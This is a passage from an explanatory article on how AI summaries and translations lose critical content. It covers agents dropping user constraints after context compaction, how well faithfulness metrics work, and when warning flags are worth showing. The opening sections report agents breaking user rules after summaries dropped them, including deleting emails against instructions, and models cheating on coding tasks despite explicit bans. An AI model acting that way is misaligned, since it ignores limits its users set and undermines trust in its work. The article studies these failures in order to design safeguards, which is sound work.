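More instructions were lost when the history was longer. On the tool-use histories, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens, but with gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt it fell to 36% at 100,000 tokens. The average summary grew only from 533 to 631 tokens, so ten times as much material had to fit in nearly the same space.

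A constraint's position also affected whether it survived. In the same setup at 100,000 tokens, the summaries kept 36% of constraints from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before compaction. Users tend to state their ground rules at the start, where they were most likely to be lost. Marking a constraint as important or repeating it helped somewhat, but the benefit of repetition leveled off.

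Agents can stop following old instructions even without compaction, because an instruction buried in a long history loses much of its effect. Wang and colleagues also asked the model to choose between an action that obeyed the constraint and one that broke it. The model chose correctly 65% of the time when the constraint was still in the full tool-use history, 46% when it had never been there, and about 98% when it came right after a summary.

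*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) isolated the effect of the summary more cleanly. Each test gave an agent a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then some ordinary work, and then a request that would break the rule. Seven models never broke the rule while it was still in the full history. After the history was summarized, they broke it in 30% of the tests. They broke it in 38% of the tests where the summary had dropped the rule and in none where the summary had kept it.

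Chen also edited summaries by hand for one model, GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of tests when the summary omitted the rule, and in none when Chen restored it. Chen then swapped the summarizers. GLM-5.1 broke rules 7% of the time when working from its own summaries and 53% when working from DeepSeek's. An agent that follows rules may therefore do so only because its summarizer preserves them.

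Violations rose most for company-specific rules such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points, compared with only 6 points for safety norms such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Models often follow safety norms without being told, but they would not guess an organization's own rules, so they need the written instructions that compaction can remove.

### Good scores with missing rules

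Most of the models in Wang and colleagues' tests were small. Salle and colleagues tested larger ones on tasks that take hours, including reproducing machine-learning papers and rebuilding a command-line program from scratch. They varied how early compaction began, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its history about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and twice at the highest, but its scores were similar. Claude Opus 4.6's scores were also similar across settings. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the paper-reproduction task fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 when compaction came early.

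The programming task had three rules against cheating. The agent could not copy the original program, use the internet or submit anything but an original implementation. On average, the first summary had already lost 0.92 of the three rules, or about a third, and the tenth had lost 1.93. Later summaries drew on earlier ones, so a rule that disappeared had little chance of returning, much as hedges seldom came back in repeated paraphrasing. The models differed greatly:

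| Model | Average number of the three rules missing from a summary | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

The scores didn't reflect this because an agent can finish the program without the rules. The agent's goal stays the same throughout, and its work is on disk, so if a summary leaves out which features are finished, the agent can check the files. But no file records that the internet was off limits, and the tests that produce the score check whether the program works, not how the agent made it.

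Real users' sessions show a similar split. Salle and colleagues studied 44 coding sessions in which people had given an agent a total of 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the specifications of what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could touch.

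The 81% is much higher than Wang and colleagues' 17%, and it is probably the better guide to current coding assistants because it comes from real instructions in real sessions. Many of those instructions were about the product itself, whereas Wang and colleagues mostly inserted constraints unrelated to the surrounding work. That difference can't explain the whole gap, because no method kept more than 28.6% even when Wang and colleagues used 126 constraints from real software issues. Their summarizers were also weaker, which probably explains part of it.

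The evidence is less clear on how often agents in ordinary work break a rule because a summary dropped it. In the programming runs, agents broke 0.6% of the rules that the latest summary had dropped and 0.3% of those it had kept. In the real sessions, among constraints that came up again, agents broke 29% of those dropped and 19% of those kept. Either difference could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 also did most of its cheating before the first compaction, when it could still see the rules.

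These results are compatible with Chen's. Chen always followed the compaction with a request that would break the rule, while half of the dropped constraints in the real sessions never became relevant again. A missing rule becomes dangerous when the agent has an occasion to break it, such as when it can delete email and is working through a large inbox.

### Keeping the rules on a separate list

Constraints were lost even though several of these prompts asked the summarizer to keep them. OpenClaw's prompt has a section headed "Constraints & Preferences", and the one that Salle and colleagues used asked for constraints that should persist. Wang and colleagues added a more explicit instruction to preserve every constraint with its conditions and details. On the chat histories, this raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another.

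They got much better results when they stopped relying on the summarizer to preserve instructions. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and checks it for instructions that should outlast the current request. If it finds one, it adds a one-sentence version to a list. The program attaches this list to the end of every summary, so the summarizer can't shorten it or leave anything out.

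The list retained 90.3% of constraints in the chats, 93.7% in the tool-use histories and 95.1% in the research histories. In the two-choice test, the share of correct choices rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Checking all the user messages in a 100,000-token history took at most 13 seconds, in chats with about 257 messages.

Chen tested a similar method, which reinserts the exact wording of a rule after each compaction. Violations fell from 30% to zero, and the method added about 47 tokens per compaction. In a separate test, agents given the reminder still completed 99% of the requests that the rules allowed.

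Some products already protect part of the history. Codex CLI puts the initial context back after compaction. According to documentation quoted in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one form of compaction keeps all earlier user messages word for word. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a way for developers to keep recent turns intact, but this wouldn't save a rule from the start of a long session. The same page suggests writing a custom prompt if the default summary drops something that matters, but the developer has to know what is missing. *Compaction*, documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, describes an option to warn the model to save content to memory before compaction, but it is off by default.

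A separate list of constraints can also be incomplete or out of date. Wang and colleagues' extractor reads only what the user writes, so it would miss a rule in a policy document that the agent opened. It did worst on constraints about actions, such as not sending messages without approval. It missed about 12% of these, and missing them can do the most harm. Its instructions cover adding constraints and skipping duplicates but not removing any, so if Yue had later told the agent to go ahead, "don't act" might have stayed on the list. Chen's method works only for rules that someone can quote, which excludes anything the user only implied.

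Even if the list is perfect, the model may see the rule and still break it. The agent in the inbox experiment deleted emails in 13 sessions even after the user had repeated the instruction. When deletion is irreversible, it would be safer for the email program itself to block it until the user clicks a button.

Storing critical items in a separate list can thus work better than asking the summarizer to be careful, but the list has to supplement the source text rather than replace it. Asgari and colleagues' clinical notes got worse when they were written from a list of facts instead of directly from the consultation. Wang and colleagues keep their list beside a summary that the model still writes from the full history, so the summary may still include a constraint that the list misses. Their extraction task is also easier, since it covers a few standing instructions rather than everything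 a doctor might need. A similar approach for human readers would be to keep a dose or prohibition in its original wording next to the summary.

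## Automatic measures of faithfulness and what they miss

A list of critical items is useful only if someone checks the output against it, and checking by hand is expensive. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan et al., 2026) estimates that paying one professional linguist to mark the errors in 10,000 translated passages costs about $49,000. Its automatic checkers check the same number for $20 to $1,720.

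Such programs work in quite different ways, and a loss that one detects can be invisible to another. An invented drug leaflet can serve as a test case:

> This drug may injure the liver. It must not be used in pregnancy.

### Counting shared words

The oldest measures compare the output with a reference, a version that a person wrote from the same source. BLEU, the best known, calculates the share of the output's words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, that also occur in the reference. It combines these shares into one score and lowers it if the output is too short. A similar measure, chrF, uses sequences of characters.

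Suppose the reference for the leaflet's second sentence is "It must not be used in pregnancy", and two systems produce these versions:

| Output | Words found in the reference | Word pairs found in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| It must be used in pregnancy | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Pregnant women must never take it | 2 of 6 | 0 of 5 |

The first output reverses the ban and gets by far the better score.

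Word overlap looks better in tests that change one thing at a time. In *DEMETR* (2022), ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, scored the correct translation higher than one with a negation error 96.3% of the time. But a harmless synonym also removes matching pairs, so a lower score doesn't show whether the meaning changed. Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023), in *BLEU Meets COMET*, point out that overlap is nonetheless sensitive to wrong numbers and names, which newer measures can miss.

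The chrF measure also still performs better than most people expected. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 scoring systems with human ratings, mostly across 16 language pairs. For single passages, it checked how often a measure ranked two translations of the same source as the human raters did. chrF scored 0.554, among the highest in the contest, though no measure reached 0.56. The organizers call the result surprising and can't fully explain it.

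A hospital that has just used AI to translate a discharge note has no human reference translation to compare it with, because if it had one, it would give that to the patient instead.

### Asking whether the source entails the output

Entailment checks compare the output with the source itself, so they need no reference. The program splits a summary into sentences or smaller claims and finds the source passages most similar to each one. A trained model M then scores how well each passage supports the sentence. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, use the best of these scores. For a summary sentence s and retrieved passages d₁ to d_K,

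score(s) = the largest of M(s, d₁), …, M(s, d_K)

The score for the whole summary is the average over its sentences.

Even if the trained model were perfect, it would miss omissions, because the test only checks whether the source supports everything in the summary. The leaflet says that the drug may injure the liver and must not be used in pregnancy. The model would reject the summary "It injures the liver" because it overstates the risk, but it would accept "It may injure the liver", which leaves out the ban on use in pregnancy.

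Weakened statements pass too, since the source normally entails them: "causes" entails "may cause". The same holds for duties in standard deontic logic, which defines an act as permitted (P) when there is no duty (O) to refrain from it:

P(act) = not O(not act)

It also assumes that the rules never require someone both to do something and to refrain from it. So if an act is obligatory, there is no duty to refrain from it, and the act is permitted:

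O(act) → P(act)

"You must finish the antibiotics" entails "you may finish the antibiotics". In the same way, the leaflet's ban on use in pregnancy entails "It need not be used in pregnancy". A summary with that sentence would pass an entailment check, although a pregnant reader could take it to mean that the choice is hers.

Logically, "must" implies "may", but automatic checkers learn from people's judgments about what follows from what, and people often take "may" to mean "may, but needn't". Some checkers will therefore mark down a text that replaces "must" with "may", but they can't be relied on to do so.

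Reversing the test to check whether the summary entails the source can catch omissions. "It may injure the liver" fails because it doesn't entail the ban. But every real summary also fails, because summaries leave things out. The reversed test makes sense for a translation, which should lose nothing, but for a summary it has to be limited to the critical items, which someone has to list first.

With the leaflet's two statements as the list, the tests give these results:

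| Summary | Does the source entail it? | Does it entail "may injure the liver"? | Does it entail "must not be used in pregnancy"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It injures the liver. | No | Yes | No |
| It may injure the liver. | Yes | Yes | No |
| It may injure the liver. It need not be used in pregnancy. | Yes | Yes | No |
| It may injure the liver. It must not be used in pregnancy. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

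Both directions are necessary. "It injures the liver" entails the first critical item, so checking the list alone would miss the lost hedge. The forward test alone would pass the second and third summaries. Together, the two tests reject every faulty version here if the list is complete. That is a serious condition, since even a model built to list an agent's standing instructions missed some.

Recent research has tested the stability of entailment checkers more than their accuracy. Mujahid and colleagues took summaries of science fiction stories, human rights judgments and computer science papers, and had GPT-4o rewrite them in seven ways that should not affect whether they are true to the source, such as simplifying them or replacing words with synonyms. They scored the originals and the rewrites with six measures, and all six gave different scores after at least some of the edits. MiniCheck,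 a small trained checker, was the most stable, but its scores were less stable when the rewrite expressed the same fact with a negation, especially for the court judgments. AlignScore, another trained checker, gave much lower scores to paraphrased summaries of the judgments than to the originals.

This is a problem for safety-critical text, which relies heavily on words like "not", "unless" and "except". A checker that marks down "Pregnancy rules out its use" but passes "It must not be used in pregnancy" would regularly raise false alarms.

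According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), entailment checkers detect coarse errors, such as a swapped name or a flipped negation. Changed quantities, reversed causes and reordered events remain hard to detect reliably. A summary that changed "every 8 hours" to "every 6 hours" might well pass the check.

### Asking both texts the same questions

Another approach is to ask questions about one text and check whether the answers match those from the other. For summaries, programs usually write the questions from the summary and answer them from both the summary and the source. Like the entailment test, this version misses omissions, because no question covers anything the summary left out.

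Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, write the questions from the source instead. Their method is for someone who reads only English and has to decide whether to hand over a translation. It has six steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the separate facts in the English sentence, 3.6 of them on average.
2. An entailment classifier compares each fact with the sentence, and the program discards any that contradict it. About 3.1 remain.
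3. Llama 3 70B writes questions from the sentence and the remaining facts.
4. The same model answers each question from the English sentence.
5. Google Translate turns the translation back into English, and the model answers the questions again from that version.
6. The program measures the similarity D of each pair of answers and averages the results.

For N questions, the score is

AskQE = [D(a₁, b₁) + … + D(a_N, b_N)] ÷ N

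where a is the answer from the source and b the answer from the backtranslation. Ki and colleagues tried several versions of D. One is word-level F1, which combines the share of each answer's words that also occur in the other.

The result depends heavily on which questions the model generates. Suppose a German translation makes the common mistake of rendering "must not" as "muss nicht", and the backtranslation reads "It does not have to be used in pregnancy". The question "May a pregnant patient take this drug?" exposes the error, because the answer is "no" from the source and "yes" from the backtranslation. But the model might instead generate "When must the drug not be used?", miss the difference in wording, and answer "in pregnancy" for both texts. The question "Which organ may the drug injure?" would not reveal a lost hedge, because the answer is "the liver" either way.

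Scoring the answers by word overlap can hide an error that the questions exposed. If the two answers are "must not be used" and "must be used", they share three words, which make up three quarters of the first answer and all of the second. F1 is then 2 × 1 × 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or 0.86, which looks like close agreement.

Backtranslation can also hide an error by reversing it. Ki and colleagues argue that a good system is unlikely to mask an error and will at worst add new ones, which would make the method too cautious. That is probably right for most errors, but a system that mistranslates "must not" as "muss nicht" ("need not") could make the opposite mistake when translating back, and the English reader would see the original ban intact.

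Ki and colleagues first tested the method on COVID-19 texts in five languages, to which GPT-4o had added errors. Translations with a spelling mistake scored 0.815 on average, and those with a changed meaning scored 0.496. Omissions also clearly lowered the score. Changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small", were hard to detect, which suggests that the method may also miss changes to hedges.

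Natural errors were much harder to separate. On biomedical translations that professionals had marked up, the average score was 0.736 for those with no real error and 0.688 for those with a critical one. Ki and colleagues then sorted the scores into two clusters, "accept" and "reject". AskQE's decisions matched the professionals' markings 75.75% of the time, compared with 68.85% for the best rival, which measures how similar the backtranslation is to the source, and at most 63.77% for xCOMET, a trained scoring model.

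That lead is less impressive than it looks, because a cruder version of AskQE, which rejected a translation only after about five mismatched answers, was right 74.19% of the time. Since the method wrote only 3.4 questions per passage on average, that rule must have accepted nearly everything. Accepting every translation unread would probably have scored about as well. A clinic needs to know how many of the dangerous translations the method accepts, and overall accuracy doesn't show that when most translations are fine.

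### Estimating the quality of a translation

Quality estimation predicts a score directly, without using questions. COMETKiwi, a widely used example, converts the source text and the translation together into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and a further layer turns those numbers into one score. Its developers trained it on translations that people had rated, so it estimates the rating a person would give. The related COMET-22 also uses a human reference translation.

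The best recent test of single errors is English to Greek. Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection*, took correct Greek translations and had two translation experts put one error into each. They then checked whether COMETKiwi gave the correct version the higher score:

| Planted error | Correct version scored higher | Average difference in score |
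|---|---|---|
| Omission | 99.3% | 0.120 |
| Negation | 99.3% | 0.105 |
| Modality | 98.0% | 0.037 |
| Number | 89.3% | 0.015 |
| Date or time | 72.0% | 0.003 |

The modality row covers both hedges and duties, so it applies directly to "may" and "must". A rate of 98% is very good, and better than one would expect from the entailment argument. COMETKiwi was trained on ratings of whole translations, so it can give a lower score to a translation that weakens "must", even though the source entails that translation.

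In practice, someone using COMETKiwi has only one translation and no correct version to compare it with. They have to judge whether its score is low, and a difference of 0.037 can easily be smaller than the ordinary variation in scores between sentences. For example, a long but accurate sentence might score 0.80, while a short one with "must" changed to "may" scores 0.82. Any threshold that rejected the mistranslation would also reject the accurate sentence.

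Numbers are an old weakness of these models. In *DEMETR*, an earlier reference-free COMET model scored the translation with the correct number higher only 53.2% of the time, little better than chance. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022) suggests that wrong numbers were too rare in the training data. Retraining with artificial errors helped, but the model still didn't match the measures that count words or characters. COMETKiwi's 89.3% is a large improvement, but its 72% on dates and times would be worrying for a discharge note with a follow-up appointment.

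Simpler tools can fill this gap. Kalogeros and colleagues also tested five general-purpose models that only measure how similar two sentences are. All five beat COMETKiwi on numbers and dates but did worse on modality and negation. A program that lists the figures in both texts and compares them would be an even simpler supplement for numbers.

A single score also doesn't show where the problem is. xCOMET gives an overall score and marks suspect words in the translation as minor, major or critical errors. In an experiment described in *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), it marked an average of 1.43 passages in each Spanish translation, but such highlights did little to improve participants' decisions. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) presents a competitor that also writes out the words around each error, to make clear which instance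 of a repeated word is wrong.

xCOMET can't highlight an omission, which leaves no words to mark. When it found nothing in the experiment, participants saw "AI did not detect any errors", which is exactly the wrong message if the ban on use in pregnancy has vanished.

### Using a language model as the judge

A language-model judge receives the source, the output and a set of instructions, and returns either a score or a list of errors with their severity. The instructions can make the judge penalize changes that the entailment test accepts. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), for example, allows its judge to call a summary faithful only if the source's main claim keeps its "original meaning and epistemic strength". Weakening the claim therefore counts against the summary, but leaving out peripheral details does not.

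Lavie and colleagues gave 12 language models a plain scoring prompt and compared them with the other measures. The second number column shows how well each measure ranked whole translation systems, based on many passages:

| Measure | What it receives | Single passages | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | Translation and human reference | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| COMET-22 | Source, translation and human reference | 0.539 | 0.709 |
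| COMETKiwi | Source and translation | 0.484 | 0.526 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | Source and translation | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| Claude 4 as judge | Source and translation | 0.352 | 0.833 |
| Sentinel-cand | Translation only | 0.494 | 0.572 |

The judges were the best at ranking systems but mediocre or worse on single passages. Averaging over many passages cancels out a lot of noise, which helps a company choose between two systems but not a patient who has only one discharge note.

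The most troubling result is in the last row. Lavie and colleagues included Sentinel-cand as a control because it scores a translation without using the source, so it can't measure faithfulness. On single passages, its scores matched human judgments slightly more often than those of COMETKiwi or GPT-4.1. Much of what these metrics measure could therefore be how good a translation looks on its own, and the losses that matter here don't make a translation look worse.

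The test setup explains some of the low scores. Developers had tuned some of the translation systems to score well on COMET-type measures, and COMET-22 did better when Lavie and colleagues left those systems out. The judges were given no worked examples.

Popov and colleagues show how much a better prompt can do. Three professional linguists marked the errors in 600 English–Russian translations. The researchers used two of the linguists as the standard and scored the third against them in the same way as the software:

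| Checker | Severe errors found | Severe flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| xCOMET-XXL | 33.5% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with an older prompt (GEMBA-MQM) | 45.0% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with short instructions and two carefully chosen examples | 74.7% | 63.5% |
| Three models, with Claude Opus 4.6 merging their reports | 82.0% | 70.6% |
| Third linguist | 65.3% | 65.3% |

Changing only the prompt raised the share of severe errors that GPT-5.4 found from less than half to three quarters. Merging reports from three different models helped further, and helped more than running one model three times. The best setup outperformed a professional at this task and cost about a twenty-eighth as much.

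The merged system still missed 18% of the severe errors. An error counted as found if the checker marked the right place, even if it rated the error as minor, and Popov and colleagues report that both models and people often underrate major errors. A hospital that acted only on flags marked "severe" would therefore catch fewer than 82% of the severe errors. On English–Chinese translations, only 9.2% of the merged system's flags matched the human markings, but the annotators had marked far fewer errors in those translations, so some of the unmatched flags were probably real errors. None of these figures separates errors involving hedges or modal verbs from other errors.

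The evidence on certainty and duty comes from narrower tests. The pairwise judge that Belem and colleagues used for certainty can replace one human rater, but the judge used on altered Quebec statutes lowered its score only slightly when "may" was changed to "must". The instructions for a judge of medical or legal text should name the changes to look for, preferably with an example of each.

### Edits that should and should not matter

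Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) compared several of these families in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* They used summaries that contained an error and versions in which a person had corrected the error with as few changes as possible. They also had GPT-4 make harmless edits to the summaries. A good measure should score the corrected version higher, and its score should not change after the harmless edits.

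QuestEval, which uses questions and answers, did not give meaningfully higher scores after the corrections. The scores from SummaC, an entailment checker, and two specially trained models often changed too much after harmless edits. MiniCheck and UniEval, another trained model, tended to give lower scores when a rewrite used "not" to express the same fact. Only the language-model judge, GPT-4o mini, consistently scored the corrected versions higher without changing its scores much for the other edits.

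The judge was less reliable when the source contradicted well-known facts. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it encyclopedia articles altered to contain such errors, along with a faithful summary that repeated the error and an unfaithful one that stated the real fact. The judge scored the unfaithful summary higher in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the article was accurate.

Newer models may do better, and 3% is not a lot, but it matters when the source is right and the model's knowledge is out of date. If a regulator halves the maximum dose of a common drug, a judge model trained on the old dose could mark down a correct summary and pass one that gives the old, now dangerous, dose.

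### How an average hides one word

Most of these measures end with an average, so one serious error may barely change the final score. In the Greek test, a negation error lowered COMETKiwi's score for a sentence by 0.105 on average. If the translation of a 20-sentence leaflet lost one "not", a drop of that size would lower the leaflet's score by about 0.005. A changed "must" or "may" would typically lower it by about 0.002.

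Lavie and colleagues estimate that two systems' average COMETKiwi scores must differ by 0.048 for there to be an 80% chance that people would see a significant difference between them. The missing "not" changes the score by about a tenth of that amount.

Averaging sentence scores can rank a dangerous summary above an acceptable one. If nine sentences of a summary score 0.95 and a false one scores 0.05, the average is 0.86. A summary with ten acceptable sentences that each score 0.85 would rank lower.

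Padding makes this worse. When Ramprasad and Wallace added an unrelated but true sentence from the source to a faulty summary, most of the measures raised its score, often by as much as correcting the error would have. Adding empty phrases typically raised the scores of the entailment-based and trained measures by 0.10 to 0.15, but hardly changed the language-model judge's scores. In one example, chosen because it was striking, AlignScore rose from 0.33 to 0.76 after the researchers added a sentence saying that the summary matched the document.

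Reporting the lowest sentence score avoids the averaging problem, and the contract study avoided it in the same way by rating each clause by its worst score. But this also produces more false alarms. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of good sentences, independently of one another, it will flag at least one sentence in 64% of perfect 20-sentence leaflets. The rule works better when it applies only to sentences that contain critical items.

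The table below compares the measures on the main kinds of loss. T marks entries based on a test, and R marks entries based on reasoning about how the measure works. The table omits xCOMET because the results for its error markings are not broken down by kind of loss.

| Measure | Strengthened hedge or duty | Weakened hedge or duty | Lost negation | Changed number or date | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
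| Word overlap with a reference | Small drop (R) | Small drop (R) | Usually scores below the correct version (T) | Sensitive to numbers (T) | Drops if the reference has the item (R) |
| Entailment from source to output | Should detect it (R) | Passes (R) | Usually detects it (T), with false alarms (T) | Unreliable on quantities (T) | Passes (R) |
| AskQE | Depends on the questions (R) | Depends on the questions (R) | Depends on the questions (R) | Probably detects it (R) | Score drops (T) |
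| Language-model judge | Hedges: about as good as one person (T). Duties: can miss "may" to "must" (T) | Hedges: about as good as one person (T). Duties: lower score for "must" to "may" (T) | Probably detects it (R) | Probably detects it (R) | Depends on the instructions (R) |
| COMETKiwi, given a correct version to compare | 98% for all modality changes (T) | 98% for all modality changes (T) | 99% (T) | Numbers 89%, dates 72% (T) | 99% (T) |
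| COMETKiwi, given one translation | Easily missed (R) | Easily missed (R) | Larger drop, still easy to miss in a long text (R) | Easily missed (R) | Larger drop, still easy to miss in a long text (R) |

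## Deciding when a loss is worth flagging

When a checker finds a possible loss, someone still has to decide whether to interrupt the reader with it. A simple rule is to show the flag if

p × H × r > c

- p is the probability that the output lost meaning at this point.
- H is the harm if it did and nobody notices.
- r is the probability that the flag leads to a correction when the loss is real.
- c is the cost of reading the flag and checking the text, which the reader pays even if nothing is wrong.

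If a suspected loss is real with probability p and would cause harm H if nobody corrected it, the expected harm without a flag is p × H. If a flag gets a real loss corrected with probability r but adds a burden c, the expected harm with the flag, including that burden, is p × H × (1 − r) + c. The flag therefore reduces expected harm by p × H × r − c, and is worth showing when that amount is positive.

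Weather forecasters use a similar rule for warnings. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* explains it with the fable. Villagers who run to the hillside incur a cost C whether or not there is a wolf, and those who stay home suffer a loss L if there is one. They should run when the probability of a wolf exceeds C ÷ L. The flagging rule adds r because a reader may see a flag and do nothing.

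Suppose a clinic measures both checking effort and harm in minutes. Checking a flag takes 2 minutes, and half of the true flags lead to a correction. If losing the pulse exception from the hospital note would do harm equivalent to 2,000 minutes, the flag is worth showing whenever p, the probability that it is true, is above 2 ÷ (2,000 × 0.5), or 0.2%. For a softened adjective that would waste 8 minutes, p has to be above 50%. These numbers are invented, and harm can't be measured precisely, but rough grades of harm are enough when the thresholds are this far apart.

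A quality estimation model's score is not p, the probability of a loss, so a COMETKiwi score of 0.82 doesn't mean an 18% chance of one. To estimate p from a score, the clinic would have to collect translations with similar scores and have bilingual staff count how many had lost information.

The value of r depends on who sees the flag and what they have to do in response. A patient can do little with "This sentence may be inaccurate" but can act on "Ask the pharmacist about the dose before you take this."

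Prescribing software provides some evidence about r. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied 123,914 prescriptions that software at a Shanghai hospital had flagged. When the software only notified the doctor, 0.99% of the prescriptions were stopped. This rose to 54.2% when the doctor had to revise the prescription or give a reason, and to 96.91% when revision was mandatory. The three levels covered different kinds of problem, so the difference in what doctors had to do can't explain the whole gap, but a flag that requires no response may well have almost no effect.

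Forcing a response also raises c. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, describes an alert that made it very hard to order a blood thinner together with a certain antibiotic. The alert delayed treatment that four patients needed immediately. Blocking a translation until someone checks it therefore makes sense only for a few critical items, and only where waiting is safe.

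### Why most flags can be false alarms

Even a fairly good checker will raise mostly false alarms if serious errors are rare. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal et al., 2023) used a quality estimation model to label 28 sentences that Google Translate had translated into Chinese. Bilingual physicians judged that 9 of the translations posed at least a moderate clinical risk. The model rated 7 of those 9 as less than "consistent" with the source, but it did the same for 7 of the other 19.

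Applied to 1,000 sentences at the harmful-error rates that Khoong and colleagues found, 2% for Spanish and 8% for Chinese, the model would produce these results:

| | If 2% are harmful | If 8% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentences | 20 | 80 |
| Harmful sentences flagged | 16 | 62 |
| Harmless sentences flagged | 361 | 339 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 4% | about 15% |

This calculation is only an illustration, because with nine harmful sentences the true detection rate could plausibly be between 45% and 94%. Mehandru and colleagues also chose sentences for their complexity and ambiguous words, so the model might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary text. Both the translation system and the quality model are now old, but a better checker would still have the same basic problem. If 2% of sentences are harmful and the checker finds 78% of them, at least half of its flags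 will be right only if it flags no more than 1.6% of the harmless sentences.

Flags can be worth checking even when only 4% of them are right. At 2 minutes each, the 377 flags in the 2% case would take about 12.5 hours to check, or 47 minutes for each harmful sentence found. A hospital might pay a translator to do that, since one avoidable readmission costs far more, but a doctor with patients waiting would probably stop reading the flags.

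The share of flags that are correct also depends on what counts as a loss. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had AI models review 1,295 possible errors in clinical notes drafted by three commercial products. When told to reject any finding they could defensibly reject, the models kept 9.3%. The same models, given the same evidence but a lenient instruction, kept 79.0%.

Neither standard is obviously correct. A physician co-author later examined nine findings that the strict reviewers had rated important but rejected, and considered all nine real failures. Before a hospital compares two checkers by their false alarms, it needs to write down which losses it wants flagged.

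### What clinical software shows about too many alerts

Hospitals have decades of experience with prescribing software that warns about allergies, doses and drug interactions. Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, counted 1,799 alerts for 160 patients at a German hospital, even though the hospital had already switched off many types of alert. Pharmacists checked 647 of them, including all the severe ones, and found that 535 were correct but only 105 mattered for the patient.

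Drug-interaction software may correctly warn that two drugs together can raise potassium, but the warning is irrelevant if the patient's potassium is normal. A flag on a changed hedge can likewise be correct but irrelevant. Changing "appears to be healing" to "seems to be healing" in a summary may slightly change the certainty, but the patient will do the same thing either way.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that clinicians' average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. Reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate, so a high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians have stopped paying attention. They may be dismissing alerts that deserve it. However, *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025), a survey of physicians at a Japanese hospital, found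 that 55% of respondents admitted to sometimes dismissing alerts without reading them, though only a quarter of those invited answered.

Researchers mainly attribute alert fatigue either to clinicians being overloaded with uninformative alerts or to their getting used to an alert and no longer noticing it. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compared these explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. Responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, which favors the overload explanation.

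This matters for hedges because they are so common. In Belem and colleagues' news-style test, flagging every change in certainty would have marked about half the sentences or more, mostly for slight changes.

If Ancker and colleagues' pattern applied to flags, extra flags would also make readers less likely to act on the important ones. Suppose a single flag about a missing exception has a 50% chance of leading to a correction. Adding five flags about slight changes would cut that to 0.5 × 0.7⁵, or about 8%. This figure is a guess, because the study looked at reminders about things like vaccines and blood tests and did not vary their number experimentally. But it shows why c should include the attention each flag takes from the others.

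Roulston and Smith (2004) reach a similar conclusion for weather warnings. If false alarms make people less likely to comply, forecasters can do better by waiting for a probability higher than C ÷ L before they warn. For hedges, this means flagging a change only when it could alter a decision, as when "may be cancer" becomes "is cancer". If a summary makes the same change to one diagnosis in three places, one flag is enough.

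Removing weak alerts seems fairly safe, though the evidence is thin. Takizawa and colleagues' hospital removed two types of alert that had interrupted doctors about 13,000 times a month, and it observed no harm to patients. Prescriptions with seven or more drugs, which one of the alerts had warned about, became slightly more common afterward.

In interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026), clinicians accepted false alarms about serious dangers but wanted less important alerts to interrupt them less. The committees that approve alerts were more worried about missing something, which tends to produce more alerts. The hospital often ran a new alert silently for a few weeks, recording when it would have appeared, before showing it to anyone. A developer of translation software could do the same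 with flags.

### Alternatives to a flag

A flag leaves the reader to deal with the problem, so it is often better to do something else:

| Option | When it is better than a flag | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the output | The software can tell exactly what the output lost | The new version may contain a new error |
| Keep the clause verbatim | The exact wording matters and the reader understands the source language | The original may be hard to understand |
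| Ask a question | The right wording depends on something the author or reader knows | Someone has to be there to answer |
| Send it to a person | The harm could be serious, the software is unreliable and the reader can wait | Delay, expense and human error |

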